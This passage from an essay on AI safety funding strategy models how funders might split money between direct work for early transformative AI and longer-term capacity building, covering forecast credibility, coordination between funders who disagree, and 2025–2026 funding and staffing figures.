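The carry-over model can include the chance of a warning. If a useful warning comes with probability q, and capacity that people redirect after it is worth v, then φ is at least q·v. An even chance of a warning and a v of 0.5 give 0.25, the level at which capacity building ties with direct work in the example with θ = 1.5. If Irving is right and q is close to zero, planning to build capacity and redirect it in an emergency adds almost nothing to φ. Capacity then has to be useful early without a change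 of plan, as when a training programme places people in current safety teams.

The second funder won't get a clear sign that the early window has closed either. Nobody will announce that scaling has failed, and staff whose jobs depend on AI arriving early will find reasons to expect it a little later. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests choosing a date in advance when people who fear imminent catastrophe should reconsider. Having a set date would make it harder to extend the window indefinitely.

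One reader objected that 2028 was too early, since most people the reader knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the likeliest period. The earlier year-by-year example supports the objection. A forecaster who started 2027 with a 50% weight on scaling would still have 41% at the start of 2029, but only 18% at the start of 2032. The funder learns the most from a review that comes after the bulk of the early branch's probability. But waiting until 2032 delays slow work by several years, so funding the founding stage of a few slow projects now makes more sense than leaving all of them until the review.

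### The cost of a missed date

If an early date passes without a dramatic change, people who publicised it may lose the trust they need for later work. Ord worries that after many such years, ideas about AI risk could seem discredited and the people who hold them could lose influence. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many media outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. The AI Futures Project had to publish a correction of common misunderstandings in January 2026. A co-author of the scenario has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing the year in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

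In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) already accuses people in the AI industry of warning for years of imminent disasters that have not happened. Jones compares these warnings with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. Careful forecasters can therefore lose credibility because of claims they never made. Jones also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from everyday harms such as copyright theft, so some of the people who lose trust in forecasters might otherwise have supported limits on AI companies.

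Recent forecasts have a better record than this criticism suggests. Todd found that almost everyone except AI company leaders had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Todd also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace continues, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029, so a forecast that was slightly too fast could look like a failure for more than a year.

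Impressive progress might also protect the reputations of people who predicted too early a date. A commenter on an earlier discussion of this problem argued that if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away, AI will still be doing remarkable things a decade from now, so few people will think the warnings were foolish. This is less reassuring for people with a two-branch view, who expect late arrival only if current methods stall. The reputational damage would then be worst in the late branch, where new fields and training programmes most need public support.

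In the model, this damage lowers θ for any direct work that depends on publicising an early date. Suppose a campaign achieves 1 unit in the early branch but reduces the field's late capacity, worth 100 units, by 2%. Its θ is −2. With p = 0.4, its expected value is 0.4 − 1.2, or −0.8, so the funder would do better to keep the money. Testing models or securing a company's computers does not cause this damage, because neither requires anyone to promise a date.

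Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Similarly, the funder that sees a 40% chance of transformative AI within five years can explain why it is paying for urgent work and say in the same announcement that the technology probably won't arrive in that time.

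## Why individuals may specialise while the field divides its effort

If the best split for the whole field puts 40% of its effort into direct work, the field can reach that total with some people doing only direct work and others only building capacity. It doesn't follow that each person should spend two days a week on direct work.

Suppose the field has 100 units to spend, the chance of early arrival is 40%, and returns are logarithmic, so the ideal split is 40 units for direct work and 60 for capacity building. Others have already committed 50 units to direct work and 40 to capacity building. One more unit would add 0.4/50, or 0.008, in direct work and 0.6/40, or 0.015, in capacity building. Whoever holds the last 10 units should put them all into capacity building, because even after that, another unit there would add 0.6/50, or 0.012, which is still more than in direct work. If the holder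 instead copied the field's ideal split and gave four units to direct work, the total would be 54:46, which is further from 40:60 than 50:50 is.

This reasoning can go wrong if many people follow it at once. Suppose ten donors with 10 units each see the same 50:40 split and all choose capacity building. The field then has 190 units, with only 26% in direct work. To bring direct work to 40%, the donors would have needed to put 26 of their 100 units into it. A donor who acts on a public claim that something is neglected should therefore consider how many others will act on it.

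Differences in skill are another reason to specialise. Suppose a researcher can produce 3 units of direct work a year or 1 of capacity building, and an organiser can produce 1 of direct work or 2 of capacity building. If both divide their time evenly, together they produce 2 units of direct work and 1.5 of capacity building. If each does only what they do best, they produce 3 and 2. The researcher should switch only if a unit of capacity building is worth more than three units of direct work, and the organiser only if it is worth less than half a unit. Between those values, the researcher should do direct work and the organiser should build capacity, even if they agree about timelines.

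Delaney advises people who already work at leading AI companies or in key government posts to focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students to focus more on longer ones, even if they all hold the same beliefs about timelines.

Some people should still do both, because the two kinds of work can help each other. A researcher who mentors students one day a week may teach better than a full-time teacher whose knowledge is two years out of date.

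### Two funders who disagree

Suppose two funders hold 50 units each and want the same outcome, but the early funder thinks early arrival is 80% likely and the late funder thinks it is 20% likely. With logarithmic returns, the early funder would want 80 of their combined 100 units to go to direct work, and the late funder would want 20.

The early funder cannot reach 80 units of direct work with its own money, so it gives all 50 of its units to direct work. That is already more direct work than the late funder wants, so the late funder gives everything to capacity building. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither funder can do better by changing only how it divides its own budget. The resulting 50:50 split looks like the plan of someone who thinks the branches are equally likely, although neither funder believes that.

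How the total is split depends on how much money each funder has as well as on what they believe. If the early funder held 70 units and the late funder 30, the total would split 70:30, whereas the average of their beliefs, weighted by money, is 62%.

A small disagreement can produce almost the same pattern. If the early funder puts a 45% probability on early arrival and the late funder puts 35%, the early funder gives 45 of its 50 units to direct work and the late funder gives none. A 10-point difference in belief leads to a 90-point difference in the share of budget spent on direct work, so an extreme budget is weak evidence that a funder holds an extreme view.

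A much larger funder can cancel out a small one's choice. Suppose the early funder, at 80%, holds 90 units and the late funder holds 10. If the late funder pays for capacity building, the early funder adds 10 units there and puts 80 into direct work. If the late funder pays for direct work, the early funder puts 70 there and 20 into capacity building. The total is 80:20 either way. This happens only if the large funder adjusts to what others fund, so a small donor should check whether it does before assuming that a gift will change the balance.

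### What coordination could add

If direct work and capacity building are the only options, the two 50-unit funders cannot both gain by bargaining over the split. Any move from 50:50 towards direct work pleases the early funder and disappoints the late one. Coordination becomes useful when there is a third option that neither would choose alone.

Suppose a fellowship places people in safety teams immediately and keeps many of them in the field for decades, so that each unit spent on it counts as 0.7 units of useful work in either branch. The early funder values a unit of direct work at 0.8 and a unit of the fellowship at 0.7, so it funds direct work. The late funder chooses capacity building for the same reason. Each branch ends up with 50 units of useful work. If both had funded the fellowship, each branch would have had 70, which both funders prefer.

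The difficulty is free-riding, or relying on others to pay for something without paying a fair share. The table shows how much useful work each funder expects, given its own beliefs.

| What the funders pay for | Early funder expects | Late funder expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its favourite | 50 | 50 |
| Both pay for the fellowship | 70 | 70 |
| Only the late funder pays for the fellowship | 75 | 45 |

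Once the late funder has paid for the fellowship, the early funder does better by going back to direct work. If the late funder expects this, it won't pay for the fellowship either. They need an agreement that each can check, such as a joint grant that goes ahead only if both contribute.

The incentive to free-ride comes from the difference in beliefs. Two funders with the same goals and forecast have no reason to free-ride, because each cares about the total and doesn't mind who pays. Sharing evidence about timelines might therefore partly replace a formal agreement.

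Economists have also designed rules for allocating pooled money. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) argues for choosing the allocation that maximises the product of the donors' utilities. In the example above, paying for favourites gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the fellowship gives 70 × 70 = 4,900, so the rule picks the fellowship. The paper also proves that the rule preserves donors' incentive to contribute, and notes that a donor's contribution can draw other people's money towards the organisations that donor likes.

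A donor may be unwilling to let a pool spend the donor's money on work the donor thinks useless. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies an arrangement in which each donor's money goes only to charities that the donor approves of. These donors care about balance, so extra money for one charity doesn't make up for a shortage at another. When each donor responds as well as possible to the others, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other distribution would help one donor without hurting another. Such donors mainly need to know one another's plans, but the early and late funders need more than that, because each is happy to let its favourite option replace the other's.

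### Funders with different patience

Funders can also disagree about when to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies donors who fund the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, only the impatient donors spend at first, and the patient ones take over later. The impatient donors have an advantage because they can spend all their money early, knowing that the patient donors will fund the good afterwards.

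Different timelines can have the same effect as different patience. If money is useful only before transformative AI arrives, a steady 10% hazard works like a 10% discount rate. Suppose a large funder expects a hazard of a, a small one expects b, and savings earn r. With logarithmic returns, the large funder spends a fraction a of its remaining money each year, so its spending after T years has changed by a factor of e^((r − a)T). The small funder's saved dollar has grown by e^(rT) and has a chance e^(−bT) of still being useful. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar is worth less in proportion to how much others are spending, so the value of waiting T years, compared with spending now, is

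e^(rT) · e^(−bT) / e^((r − a)T) = e^((a − b)T)

The return on savings cancels out. If the large funder expects a 10% hazard and the small one expects 3%, the small funder values a dollar saved for 20 years about four times as highly as a dollar spent today. The smaller its share of the money, the longer it can wait before its spending noticeably lowers the value of the next dollar. Trammell therefore finds that the benefit of acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient donor's share shrinks towards zero.

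The formula assumes that the large funder is running down its money, but the opposite is happening in AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical safety, security and field building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. If other donors' spending grew at the same rate, a small donor who held a dollar from 2025 to 2026 would have had to nearly triple it to do as much good. Waiting might become attractive again if today's donors spend most of their money by the early 2030s and transformative AI still hasn't arrived.

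Cook and Corlouer's spending model leaves out this kind of interaction because it gives all the money to one funder. Trammell reviewed the model in 2022 and thought its approach was largely right for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, if AI developers and others act independently of it. Anyone who controls only part of the budget is playing a game with the other funders, and games quickly become too hard to solve as a modeller adds detail. Trammell didn't know whether AI safety was close enough to having a single funder. Cook replied that it probably was, because people in the field share the goal of avoiding catastrophe. But the early and late funders share that goal too and still end up with opposite budgets.

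### The dispute over the present balance

People who follow the field closely disagree about whether it favours immediate or longer-term work. Ord, who wants the wider world to do more about early arrival, thinks people already working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. His evidence is that he sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He also says the full portfolio is hard to know, and what people call for may differ from what they fund.

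Benson-Tilsen makes the stronger claim that efforts to reduce existential risk put far too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Levin suspects that the field already divides its effort roughly as it should. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines.

In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens makes nearly the opposite complaint to Benson-Tilsen's. He thinks much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts suggest a 25–75% chance of it arriving within five to ten years. His main example is AI policy. Ideally, researchers would spend 10 or 20 years writing reports until they agreed on how to govern AI, and advocates would then push for those policies. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that three people research AI governance for every one who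 advocates for it, and wants more people to draft laws and talk to policymakers now.

Dickens and Benson-Tilsen could be describing some of the same organisations. A group that spends years studying how to regulate today's AI companies is working on an early-branch problem, but it may produce results only in the late branch, when those companies and their methods may no longer matter. The field could therefore have too little useful work for either branch, and moving money from one side to the other would not fix that.

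*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal, compares types of work instead of timelines. Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, calls such work "massively underrated". She thinks many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring could start or help lead a top capacity-building organisation, and would achieve more that way. Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research told her that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many could.

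This claim is about the next person hired, which is relevant to deciding how to divide effort, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. The survey covers people whose careers had already turned towards these risks, so it cannot show how many attempts to bring people in failed. It also doesn't measure what the same money would have achieved in research, and Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two uses of money.

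A better sign comes from MATS, which began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant and a first cohort of five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security. In the earlier comparison, growth lost its advantage over direct research if only a fifth of the boost lasted. The MATS figure is far higher, but most alumni finished recently, and some would have entered the field anyway.

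### What the funding and staffing figures can settle

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving made $400 million, or 72%. Its forecast for 2026 is roughly $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 56%, even though its own giving would more than double, because the forecast also includes about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The author got the Longview figure by doubling the first-half growth in a total on Longview's website. If these estimates are roughly right, treating the field as a single funder was more accurate in 2025 than it is now.

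A funder with 56% of the money can still strongly influence how the total is divided. It could bring direct work to 40% of all grants, for example, unless the other funders put more than about 90% of their money there. Coefficient Giving describes a similar method. In a letter, its CEO writes that it has tried to make the next dollar equally valuable in each of its funds, and that it spreads its AI grants across work that looks good in many possible futures. It also specialises internally, with one team focused on short timelines and others that hedge across dates. The CEO adds that many of its best grants needed staff to find a founder first, and that this work competes with the effort to get the most from the next dollar.

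In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $157 million for technical safety, and its capacity-building team gave a little over $150 million, mostly for AI. That would be close to an even split between the two branches if technical safety served only the early branch and capacity building only the late one.

But these budget labels don't match the branches. Coefficient Giving expects many of its capacity-building grants to include direct work. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a defender of the work says that newcomers, including some university students, often do something useful within a year. If half the capacity-building money serves the early branch, that branch gets 76% of the combined total. If instead half the technical money mainly produces researchers for later, the early branch gets 26%. The two budgets are therefore consistent with both Ord's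 worry and Dickens's.

Staff numbers have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) sorts organisations by topic, not by timeline. It counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It classes MATS and two other organisations that train or host researchers as technical groups, with 48 staff between them.

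The list allows a rough check of Benson-Tilsen's complaint. Its active groups in agent foundations, the theory of how any goal-directed system should reason, have eight staff in total, and one other researcher works on brain-like AI. These nine people make up 1.5% of the 604 technical staff. Even if the list missed four out of five such people, their share would be under 8%, so research that doesn't depend on current methods is clearly rare. Its rarity may not be a mistake if, as Ord argued in 2014, most detailed research on a distant danger should wait.

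The individual counts are also uncertain. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said its technical staff should be listed as 18 instead of 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

Rejected applications would help show whether the next dollar does more good in direct work or in capacity building, because they show what extra money could buy. Better counts would not show this. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals, so a donor with $10 million could ask its grantmakers for the best proposal they rejected on each side and compare the two.
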